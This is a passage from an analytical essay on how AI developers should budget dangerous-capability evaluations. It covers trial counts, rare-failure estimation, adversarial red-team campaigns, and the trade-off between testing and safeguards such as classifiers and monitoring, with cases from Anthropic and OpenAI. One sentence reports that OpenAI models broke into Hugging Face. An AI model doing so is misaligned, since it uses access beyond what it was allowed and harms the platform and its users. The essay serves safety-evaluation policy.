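The first row is zero because the prior already equals the threshold. In the other rows, a clean result from the listed number of trials only just permits deployment, so the test becomes valuable only with more trials.

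The criterion measures how much a clean result would prove, but a developer also has to consider how likely a safe model is to produce one, which depends heavily on *r*. With *p* at 1% and *r* at 0.5, a safe model fails once in 200 trials on average, so it has only a 2% chance of passing all 787 trials. A developer that insisted on a clean result would hold back nearly every safe model. If safe models failed a hundredth as often as unsafe ones (*r* = 0.01), the developer would need only about 400 trials, and a safe model would pass them all 96% of the time.

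One way round this is to allow a few failures. Kaur calculates that when *p* is 1%, a single failure in 520 trials still lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nearly seven, because an unsafe model would fail about five times on average. When *p* is 0.1%, one failure in 520 instead raises those odds by about half. Distinguishing similar rates reliably takes far more data. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model fails half as often as another whose rate is 1%.

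### Where a benchmark can no longer help

A developer can afford only so many trials. If the most it can run is *N*, the criterion gives the lowest rate at which a clean result could still be strong enough:

*p*ₘᵢₙ ≈ −ln τ / (*N*(1 − *r*)).

Kaur calls this a boundary. With *N* at 100,000 and *r* at 0.5, a clean result can't halve the odds if *p* is below about one in 72,000, and it can cut them a hundredfold only if *p* is at least about one in 11,000. For dangers below the boundary, Kaur argues, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below it, because the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

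The boundary assumes that the trials are approximately independent. Prompts written from the same template are not, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts.

The boundary for halving the odds also depends on *N*, which varies widely with the type of test. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, or about 3.1 million answers per model. With that many independent trials, the boundary would drop to about one in 2.3 million, although repeated answers to one request are not independent evidence about other requests. Those were also short answers from small models. If each trial is a long task for an AI agent, even 1,000 trials may be too expensive, and the boundary would be much higher.

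A developer can also move a danger across the boundary by changing what it counts as a failure. If it counts borderline answers as well as plainly harmful ones, *p* rises and the developer needs fewer trials. This helps only if borderline answers are a good sign that the model would also give harmful ones.

### A threshold on a capability score

Many capability tests measure a score, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes, rather than detect a rare failure. The developer wants to know whether the true score is above or below a threshold, so the amount of testing needed depends on how far the true score is from the threshold.

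Let *d* be that distance and σ the standard deviation of the result of a single trial. The average of *n* trials has a standard error of σ/√*n*. To tell with 95% confidence which side of the threshold the model is on, the developer needs *d* to be at least about 1.64 standard errors, so

*n* ≥ (1.64σ/*d*)².

The number of trials therefore grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance takes four times as many trials. Ray and Thakkar give the same scaling for software, where the number of test runs needed to estimate a failure rate grows with the inverse square of the permitted error.

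Suppose a model's true score is 40%. Showing that it is under a threshold of 60% takes about 16 tasks. With a threshold of 50% it takes about 65 tasks, with 45% about 260, and with 41% about 6,500. These figures assume that the measured score is also exactly 40%. To have an 80% chance of showing that the true score is under the threshold, the developer needs more than twice as many tasks.

As the developer makes the threshold stricter by lowering it from 60%, the test needs steadily more tasks until the threshold reaches the model's score of 40%, and then it needs fewer again. At a threshold of 20%, about 16 tasks are enough to show that the model is over it. Lowering the threshold therefore requires more testing only while it brings the threshold closer to the model's score.

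The developer doesn't know the score in advance, so it makes sense to start with a small test and continue only if the result is close to the threshold. Ray and Thakkar warn that ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for this. Those intervals assume a sample size fixed beforehand, so a tester who stops as soon as the interval looks good will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. Wider intervals called confidence sequences remain valid whenever the tester stops.

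### A threshold on task length

A capability threshold can also be based on the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) uses METR's data to model what happens when evaluators can't afford the longest tasks.

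In the model, an AI system's chance of success falls along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as tasks get longer. Bova assumes that time horizons double about every seven months, the trend in METR's data at the time, and projects them at three-month intervals from 2025 to 2030. The curve's steepness varied quite a lot between real systems, so Bova uses the average.

Bova then estimates how the cost of running a task depends on its length, accounting for failed attempts, which tend to cost less. Doubling the length typically doubled the cost, so an earlier trigger can be cheaper to test. Bova's threshold is a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days. If a developer instead used a threshold of 18 hours, a sixteenth as long, the same number of tasks around the threshold would cost about a sixteenth as much. The developer would probably save on human baselines too, since it would pay people for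 hours of work rather than weeks. The saving may not last, because models reach an earlier trigger sooner, and a developer that wants to know how much more dangerous they have become will then need longer tasks.

In Bova's model, a full evaluation covers task lengths from where the system succeeds 90% of the time to where it succeeds 10% of the time, with equal numbers of tasks at each doubling of length. When the budget falls short, evaluators drop the hardest tasks first. Because those tasks are the most expensive, dropping them shortens the range relatively little. By Bova's cost formula, halving the budget removes roughly the longest doubling, and cutting it by 90% removes a little over three doublings.

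Bova simulated many such evaluations and compared two ways of estimating a system's ability. One is METR's, which fits a logistic curve to the results and reads off the time horizon. The other extends common practice, in which evaluators add up the success rates at different difficulties and give harder tasks more weight. Bova set the threshold for this score at about 62.5, which is what a system with a 12-day horizon would score on the full evaluation. The detection lag is the median extra time before the evaluation shows that a system has crossed the threshold, counting only the simulations in which the evaluation detects the crossing.

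The weighted score worked well only with close to the full budget. With less money, it detected the crossing late and became increasingly likely to miss it for the whole period up to 2030, because a system can't earn points on tasks that the evaluators have dropped. The logistic method had no such lag, even under large budget cuts, because it can extrapolate from the shorter tasks that remain. Bova calls the lags substantial and graphs the detection rates, but doesn't give the lags in months.

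How much a developer can rely on this result depends on whether real systems follow the logistic curve. Bova generated the simulated results from a logistic curve, so the method that fits one was already using the right shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) tests that shape against results from 26 AI systems. The standard curve fits worst for mid-strength systems of the GPT-4 era, but it is nearly identical to two alternatives for the strongest systems. That is reassuring for current models, at least on tasks of the lengths tested, but it is weaker support for extrapolating to tasks much longer than any in the evaluation, as a developer on a tight budget would be doing.

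*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents an earlier model of how lag depends on the amount of testing. The model orders tests by the severity of the danger each can detect and estimates a system's danger as the most severe danger found. The chance of missing a crossing falls exponentially with the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. If that sensitivity is a constant *k* per unit of danger, the system has to pass the threshold by about 3/*k* units (the rule of three again) before the tests have a 95% chance of detecting the crossing. Doubling *k* therefore halves the overshoot. The paper recommends dividing investment between tests for more severe dangers and tests close to what current systems can do.

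### Getting more evidence from each trial

All these numbers depend on how much a single trial reveals. In bits, Kaur's measure of evidence, this is

|log₂[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]|,

where *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the chances that one trial draws harm from an unsafe model and from a safe one. A fixed prompt with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% provides about 0.0007 bits, compared with 3.17 for the red-team campaign with rates of 90% and 10%. The bits from independent campaigns add up.

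Two clean campaigns are therefore enough to cut the odds tenfold, and three are enough to cut them a hundredfold. In the running example, one campaign is worth nothing at a threshold of 0.1%. If the developer deploys only when every campaign is clean, two campaigns are worth $27 million and three are worth $64 million. With a discriminating test, a stricter threshold requires one or two more campaigns instead of thousands more trials.

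These rates are illustrative. To find *q*₁, a developer has to measure how often campaigns succeed against a model it knows has the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The campaigns also have to be independent, each with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the others. If an expert tries 100 prompts, each based on the last response, the prompts together count as one trial.

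Adversarial search improves on random testing by concentrating on the situations where a model is most likely to fail. Uesato and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 in simulations of a racing car and a humanoid robot. A typical fully trained humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would therefore have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding a fall, more episodes than the humanoid's entire training.

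They instead trained a predictor on data from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed much more often, and used it to choose the starting conditions for each test. In the median case, this search found a failure in 198 times fewer episodes for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid.

Measuring how often failures happen is harder than finding one. To estimate the rate, Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling, which weights each result to correct for the deliberate choice of hard cases. To get an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, this method needed 14 times fewer episodes than random testing for the car and 34 times fewer for the humanoid. These smaller reductions are the relevant ones for a developer that wants to show its model is under a limit, because it has to estimate the failure rate. The method assumes that weaker agents fail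 in ways related to the final agent's failures.

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to language models. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample answers from the altered model, and then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

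Such low rates are worth measuring because a harmful answer that is rare in one attempt can become likely over many. When Angell and colleagues took one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they took 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless-looking rewrites of a request also often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude, and one raised another model's estimated rate from zero to 14%.

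The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automated judge of harm. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to small models that don't reason step by step. They also used their estimates and extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to predict the highest rate among untested requests. The predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. They split 7,725 rewrites of 309 requests at random, so most of the untested requests were variants of ones they had already measured.

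*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses multilevel splitting for even rarer events, which breaks an unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could be nine steps in a row that each have a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the method keeps the samples that have come closest to the event and makes varied copies of them. Parulekar and Liu estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and checked them against more than 4 billion random samples. Importance sampling over input texts often failed in this range because it found no triggering text and estimated the probability as zero.

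The models tested had only one to four layers, and the event was the choice of a particular next word or word fragment rather than a harmful answer. Multilevel splitting was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, a rival method that tended to overestimate did better. This matters for strict thresholds because a developer with a high loss ratio may prefer a cruder method that exaggerates the risk.

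Proof can reduce the number of trials further. Ray and Thakkar combine random testing with automated reasoning about a program's code. If a proof shows that failures can happen only in a region that receives a fraction *w* of the inputs, the tester can run every trial inside that region and needs only *w* times as many. For a limit of one failure in a billion runs, the requirement falls from 3 billion clean runs to 3 million if the region receives a thousandth of the inputs, and to 3,000 if it receives a millionth.

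Ray and Thakkar's tool handles ordinary programs whose input distribution is known. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that exact proofs about neural networks become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. A developer therefore can't use them to confine a large language model's failures to a known region of inputs, but might still use a proof on the conventional software around the model, such as the code that decides which requests reach it. The saving would depend on how often real requests fall in the dangerous region, and an attacker who finds that region can send every request there.

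## How much should be spent, and when are safeguards the better purchase?

A developer should keep running trials as long as the next one prevents more expected harm than it costs. To find the stopping point in the running example, suppose that each trial costs *c* and detects the problem in an unsafe model with probability *p* (the detection rate), and that a safe model never fails a trial. The new figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

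### The best number of trials

Take a developer whose threshold is stricter than its prior, so that it holds the model back by default. It runs *n* trials and deploys only if they are all clean. An unsafe model passes them all with a probability of about *e*⁻ᵖⁿ. After paying for the trials, the developer's expected outcome is

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qCe*⁻ᵖⁿ − *cn*.

One more trial reduces the expected harm by about *qCpe*⁻ᵖⁿ. Setting this equal to the price of a trial gives the best number:

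*n* = (1/*p*) ln(*qCp*/*c*).

Suppose a trial costs $1,000 and *p* is 0.1%. If the harm is $10 billion (a threshold of about 1%), the developer should run about 6,215 trials, for $6.2 million. If the harm is $100 billion (a threshold of about 0.1%), it should run about 8,517 trials, for $8.5 million. Each tenfold increase in the harm adds only $2.3 million to the budget.

Spending grows slowly because each trial removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. At the best number of trials, the remaining expected harm is always *c*/*p*, or $1 million here. A developer that faces a larger harm needs more trials to reach that level, but every 2,303 extra trials cut the risk tenfold.

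The benefit *B* doesn't appear in the formula, so a developer whose threshold is stricter only because its model has become less valuable shouldn't run more trials. With the harm at $1.9 billion, the best programme has about 4,554 trials and costs $4.6 million. It remains the best as *B* falls from $100 million to about $6 million, which lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.3%. If *B* falls further, the model isn't worth the cost of testing, and the developer should spend nothing.

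*The Law of Large Demand for Information* (Moscarini and Smith, 2002) proves that when observations are cheap, the number worth buying grows only logarithmically as their price falls. Its examples include tests of new cars, aircraft and spacecraft, where one more observation costs little compared with what is at stake. The theorem assumes that every test result can occur whether or not the danger is present. The running example breaks that assumption, because only an unsafe model can fail, but its formula is also logarithmic.

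Moscarini and Smith also found that people should buy fewer observations when each one is more informative, if observations are cheap enough. In the running example, a method with a detection rate of 1% instead of 0.1% cuts the best programme from 6,215 trials to 852, and its cost from $6.2 million to about $850,000. A developer that spends less on evaluation than its rivals may therefore have a better method. When there are more than two possibilities, they showed that the two hardest to tell apart largely determine how many observations to buy in large samples. If an unsafe model might have any of several flaws, the flaw that testing exposes least often will largely determine the cost of evaluation.

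### Where spending collapses

Now suppose *p* is only 0.001%, or one in 100,000, and the harm is $10 billion. The formula gives about 161,000 trials, which would cost $161 million and still leave $100 million of expected harm. The developer can gain at most $95 million from testing, the expected benefit of releasing a safe model, so it should run no trials and hold the model back.

The formula goes wrong here because it finds the best programme among those large enough to lead to deployment, without checking whether any of them is worth having. Moscarini and Smith draw the general warning from Radner and Stiglitz's theorem: comparing the value of one more observation with its price isn't enough to tell a buyer how much to buy. The developer also has to check that

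(*c*/*p*)[1 + ln(*qCp*/*c*)] ≤ (1 − *q*)*B*.

The left side is the cost of the trials plus the expected harm that remains after them. Both depend on *c*/*p*, the average cost of exposing one failure in an unsafe model. If the harm is $10 billion, the programme stops being worthwhile when *c*/*p* reaches about $23 million. At $1,000 a trial, that is a detection rate of about one in 23,000. As the detection rate falls towards this point, the best budget rises to about $72 million, then drops to zero.

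| Harm *C* | Threshold *t* | Best spending, *p* = 0.1% | Best spending, *p* = 0.01% | Best spending, *p* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.9 billion | 5% | $4.6 million | $23 million | 0 |
| $10 billion | 1% | $6.2 million | $39 million | 0 |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $8.5 million | $62 million | 0 |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% | $10.8 million | 0 | 0 |

A stricter threshold can therefore mean spending slightly more, several times more, or nothing at all. A tenfold cut in the tolerated failure rate moves the developer one column right, and a tenfold rise in the stakes moves it down about one row. In the middle column, spending rises to about $85 million as the harm approaches $1 trillion, then drops to zero.

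A developer that would deploy without testing doesn't face this cliff. Its first trial is worthwhile whenever *qCp* is greater than *c*, so its spending rises smoothly from zero as the harm grows. By contrast, a developer that holds back by default loses money on any programme of fewer than about 1,680 trials when the harm is $10 billion and *p* is 0.1%.

The cost of building a test brings the cliff closer. It doesn't affect the best number of trials, but the developer has to recover it from the same $95 million. With the harm at $100 billion and *p* at 0.01%, testing has an expected gain of $23 million before the cost of building the test. The developer shouldn't test if it would first have to spend $25 million on a realistic network for the model to attack.

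### Safeguards as a third option

Holding the model back isn't the only alternative to testing. The developer can also add safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, and release the model without settling how dangerous it is. Let the safeguards cost *S*, including any loss of usefulness, and let *g* be the fraction of the harm that still gets through. The expected outcome is then

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qgC* − *S*.

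Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million and stop 99% of the harm. The next table compares the expected gain, after all costs, from testing, from safeguards and from both, using the best number of trials in each case.

| Harm *C* | Detection rate *p* | Testing only | Safeguards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $88 million | $80 million | $82 million |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | $46 million | $80 million | Tests not worth adding |
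| $10 billion | 0.001% | 0 (hold back) | $80 million | Tests not worth adding |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | $85 million | $35 million | $80 million |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | $23 million | $35 million | $59 million |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | 0 (hold back) | $35 million | Tests not worth adding |

Safeguards are the better purchase when the danger is hard to detect, but larger stakes alone don't favor them. Raising the harm from $10 billion to $100 billion costs the developer that relies on safeguards $45 million, because the safeguards still let 1% of the harm through. It costs the developer that relies on testing only $2 million when *p* is 0.1%, and $23 million when *p* is 0.01%. This would change if the developer could reduce the remaining 1% at a reasonable price.

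Having safeguards available also makes evaluation less valuable. With the harm at $10 billion, a perfect test was worth $95 million when the developer's only alternative was to hold the model back. If the developer can instead deploy with safeguards for a gain of $80 million, the same test is worth only $15 million. It saves the cost of the safeguards when the model is safe and prevents the remaining harm when it isn't. With the harm at $100 billion, the test is still worth $60 million, so the case for continuing to test a model that has safeguards is strong when the stakes are very high.

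The value of safeguards also depends on the prior probability that the model is unsafe. The table assumes that an unsafe model brings no benefit even with safeguards. If safeguards let it earn the full $100 million, they would be worth another $5 million at a prior of 5% and another $50 million at a prior of 50%. Testing alone can't recover this money, because a developer that finds its model unsafe would still have to hold it back. A developer that already thinks its model probably has a dangerous capability therefore has less reason to pay for tests to confirm it and more reason to pay for safeguards.

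But a developer also has to test its safeguards. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 attacks, all of them unsuccessful, to show that fewer than 1% succeed, and about 30,000 to show that fewer than 0.01% do. These are minimums because real attackers learn from their failures. Safeguards save the most when they are easier to measure than the danger they protect against. That is plausible for a filter that a developer can attack automatically, but much less so for protection against spies.

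Small companies may also find safeguards too expensive. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), METR's policy director, discusses this problem for AI companies with fewer than 30 employees. Painter was told that a team of 30 might have to stop all other work to meet the security requirements. A larger company could spread the same requirements over many more staff and products.

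### When developers could not rule a danger out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards before finding out whether a model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains one such decision, for Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set of protections that Anthropic's policy required for models past the lower of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had found the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below that threshold not to need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

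In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, saying it could not rule out that the model needed them. It also said that a model's status takes longer to determine as the model nears a threshold, as one would expect if halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the number of trials needed. Anthropic continued to evaluate Opus 4 after the release and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold.

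The protections included real-time classifiers that block help with biological weapons, a bug bounty for finding ways around them, and more than 100 security controls to stop outsiders stealing the model. Anthropic said it acted early to have the protections ready before a model definitely required them, and to have time to improve them. Both reasons make safeguards a better purchase than the table suggests. Anthropic could use much of the same system for later models, whereas a test result applies only to the model tested.

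OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use other software. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but would treat it as High. OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model across it.

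The test results were inconclusive. ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert on open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Experts thought it could considerably help people with laboratory experience, but that novices would still need practical skills. They also thought some of its mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI would probably have needed a large study of real novices to settle the question. Instead, it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to flag suspicious requests for expert review, according to Fortune (2025).

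OpenAI's approach to cybersecurity shows how a developer can use fairly cheap tests to decide when to add safeguards. Before any of its models had reached the High level in this field, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model might. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three "canary" tests, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considered strong results on all three necessary for High capability but not sufficient, because the simulated networks lacked the active defenders and clutter of real ones. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

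OpenAI said that it couldn't be certain the model was High but couldn't rule it out. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, the model succeeded in 86% of attempts at network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage scenarios. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 with safeguards that had taken months to prepare, including monitoring, action against accounts that misuse the model, and identity checks for frequent users of its riskier abilities.

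This is a sensible way to use a test that raises many false alarms. When a flag leads the developer to add safeguards rather than hold the model back, the developer loses only what the safeguards cost if the alarm is false, not the whole benefit of release. It can therefore set the trigger low.

Astra was a harder case because it approached OpenAI's highest level, Critical. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability, based on internal tests and expert assessments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by expanding its testing, pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and slowing Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. By September 1, OpenAI had enough evidence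 to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold.

It is hard to say how much of the disruption at OpenAI that summer was due to Astra's test results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that work on safeguards became more urgent because of the early evidence about Astra and because other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) links the company's two-week pause in training new models to the break-in, which it says didn't involve Astra.

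The extra testing of Astra took 25 days and replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite answer. OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex without one. This fits the running example, where testing keeps more of its value alongside safeguards when the stakes are higher. Astra's safeguards were also more of a burden. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that they might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop it, even in work unrelated to cybersecurity. The more a safeguard interferes with ordinary use, the more a developer should spend to find out whether it is needed.

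### Can precaution become an excuse?

A developer that can always say it is being cautious has less reason to find out what its models can do. Soon after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold but would treat it as High as a precaution. In February 2026, it was still treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had.

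The safeguards may also be hard to check. The post *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique of that model's evaluations, says that OpenAI didn't state whether it had put its High security controls in place, and that such a claim would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside." If outsiders can't verify either the danger or the safeguards, a precautionary label may not mean much.

Painter also criticizes how companies report their tests. To show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer should give it harder and harder tasks until it fails. But companies can easily end up describing interesting results without establishing an upper limit on the model's ability. Painter therefore wants outside experts to review evaluations and how companies interpret them.

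Defenders of precaution reply that waiting for proof would be worse. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Fortune quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who believed that releasing the model without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". Precise measurement is also getting harder. METR spent months devising AI research tasks that take experts a full working day, and models already did about as well as people did in their first two hours. Painter expects developers to rely less on showing that a model can't do something and more on monitoring and other controls.

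The defence is convincing on whether to add safeguards, but a developer still needs measurements to show that its safeguards are good enough and that the model hasn't crossed the next threshold, where they would no longer be enough. Anthropic showed the second for Opus 4 when it ruled out the need for ASL-4, its next safety level. If a developer also stops testing for these things, its precaution looks more like an excuse.

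Leaving the original question open has a downside, though, mostly for people other than the developer. Once a developer has built its safeguards, learning that a model was dangerous may not change the developer's decisions, but it would help governments and other developers prepare. Cottier, in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, points out that once a leading model has a new capability, running models with that capability quickly becomes much cheaper, so many more people can use it. Without expensive evaluations of the first models to have the capability, the effects of this wider use would be hard to foresee.

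### What evaluations cost

Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost "on the order of millions of dollars per year". That is similar to the cost of the cheapest programmes in the running example, but it is a rough figure from a short talk, not from any company's accounts.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured one part of the cost in more detail, using market prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and the number of tokens (pieces of text) that models used on three public benchmarks, which covered advanced science questions, competition mathematics and software repairs. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year, although the data on software repairs were too sparse to establish that the price fell there at all. But the price of running the best model available rose by a factor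 of three to 18, because the best models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

A developer testing a new frontier model faces the rising price of a trial. A tenfold increase in that price, *c*, raises *c*/*p* as much as a tenfold fall in the detection rate, *p*. With the harm at $10 billion and *p* at 0.1%, the best budget is $6.2 million at $1,000 a trial, $39 million at $10,000 and zero at $100,000. If the price rose tenfold each year, which is within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for benchmarks, a programme that was well worth running at $1,000 a trial this year would not be worth running in two years.

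However, the price of a trial varies widely. Gundlach and colleagues cite about $3,000 per task when OpenAI ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, while a single short answer can cost well under a dollar. At $1 a trial, the developer in the running example could spend $850,000 on about 850,000 trials to look for a failure that appears once in 100,000. The collapse in spending is therefore mainly a problem for long tasks and other expensive tests.

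Expert time also adds to the cost of evaluations. For one of its biology evaluations of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had seven experts spend three to five hours each with the model, or 21 to 35 hours in total. In another, two virologists from the evaluation group SecureBio spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from it. OpenAI also had 19 scientists with doctorates answer laboratory questions to provide a human baseline. These efforts are small compared with the harm a catastrophe could cause. Apollo's 2026 pilot at OpenAI is much larger, at 24 person-months. If a person-month cost $25,000 (an assumption, since the fee isn't known), the pilot would cost $600,000.

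Spending on safeguards is just as hard to put in dollars. Anthropic said in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or closely related roles. It described the extra computing cost of its classifiers only as "moderate", while OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

These figures are not enough to set an evaluation budget. To use the formula, a developer would need to know what it spends on each dangerous-capability test, including staff time and the cost of delay, and how often that test flags a model known to be dangerous. Outsiders would need the same figures to judge whether the developer was spending enough. Gundlach and colleagues call on evaluators to publish their costs and computing use alongside their scores.

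## How should a budget be divided among several thresholds?

A developer usually has several thresholds to test against and only one budget. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI therefore has to check every new model against six thresholds, and whether the model has reached them is much more uncertain for some than for others.

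### Equal marginal value

The developer should spend each dollar where it adds the most value. If an extra dollar is worth $5 in cyber testing and $2 in biology testing, moving a dollar from biology to cyber gains $3. The developer should keep moving money until an extra dollar is worth the same in every area it is paying to test, and no more than that in the areas it leaves out. If *V*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) is the value of spending *x*ᵢ on area *i*, the rule is

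*V*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = λ wherever *x*ᵢ > 0,

where λ is what one more dollar of total budget would be worth. A developer that can also choose the size of its budget should stop when λ falls to one dollar, which is the stopping rule from the running example.

Suppose the developer has three areas (biology, cyber and autonomy) with two levels in each. For each level, it has a test like the earlier one, which flags 90% of models over the level and 10% of models under it, and it has to decide whether to treat its model as over or under. Treating the model as under gains $100 million if correct and causes a harm *C* if wrong. Treating it as over gains and costs nothing. The priors and harms in the table are invented.

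| Level | Prior | Harm *C* | Threshold *t* | Probability after a pass | Probability after a flag | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | 90% | $1.9 billion | 5% | 50% | 98.8% | 0 |
| Biology, Critical | 0.01% | $99.9 billion | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.09% | 0 |
| Cyber, High | 50% | $500 million | 16.7% | 10% | 90% | $20 million |
| Cyber, Critical | 2% | $9.9 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 15.5% | $68 million |
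| Autonomy, High | 10% | $500 million | 16.7% | 1.2% | 50% | $36 million |
| Autonomy, Critical | 0.1% | $9.9 billion | 1% | 0.01% | 0.9% | 0 |

The test is worthless for Critical biology, even though that level has the strictest threshold and the worst possible harm. A flag would raise the probability that the model is over the level to only 0.09%, which is still within the threshold. At the High level for biology, the developer is already so sure the model is over that level that a pass would still leave the probability at 50%, ten times the threshold. A better test would not change the ranking much. Even a perfect test would be worth only about $10 million at each of the three levels where this one is worth nothing, compared with $98 million for Critical cyber.

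The rule therefore gives no special priority to the strictest threshold or the most frightening risk. A larger harm makes it more valuable to catch a mistake, but only where a test result could change what the developer does. OpenAI sets priorities partly by severity. It puts biological tests ahead of chemical ones because biological threats could do more damage, and it uses the biological results as indicators for both. Using one test for two dangers is efficient if the two dangers require overlapping abilities. Severity alone would be a weak reason to keep paying for biological tests whose results OpenAI could already predict.

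A model over Critical is nearly always over High as well, although the table treats the levels as separate. If a model clearly can't do the tasks that define High, the developer can rule out both levels with one test. It makes sense to begin with the lower level unless an earlier model has already crossed it.

When the developer is buying trials rather than whole tests, the rule has a simple form. Let *R*ᵢ be the expected harm that remains in area *i* after the trials so far. One more trial costs *c*ᵢ and removes about *p*ᵢ*R*ᵢ of that harm, so the developer should make *p*ᵢ*R*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ equal across the areas. This means

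*R*ᵢ ∝ *c*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ.

If a cyber trial costs $1,000 and detects the problem 1% of the time, *c*/*p* is $100,000. If an autonomy trial costs $10,000 and detects it 0.1% of the time, *c*/*p* is $10 million. The developer should then leave a hundred times as much expected harm in autonomy as in cyber, because moving money from cyber to autonomy to even them out would increase total expected harm.

The rule can fail when useful tests come only in large pieces. Suppose the tests for High cyber, High autonomy and Critical cyber cost $1 million, $2 million and $10 million, and are worth about $20, $18 and $7 per dollar spent. With $3 million, the developer should buy the two cheaper tests, which are worth $56 million together. With $10 million, it can't afford all three and should buy only the Critical cyber test, which is worth $68 million, even though it has the lowest value per dollar.

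Spreading a budget thinly causes a similar problem when the thresholds are strict, because a small amount of testing may be worth nothing. Suppose three areas each match the earlier case with a harm of $10 billion, a 5% prior and a detection rate of 0.1%. At $1,000 a trial, $3 million split evenly pays for 1,000 trials in each area, which is too few to justify release in any of them. Spending it all on one area pays for 3,000 trials and is worth about $70 million. A developer with a small budget and several strict thresholds should therefore test one area properly and take precautions in the rest.

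### Sending trials where the answer is close

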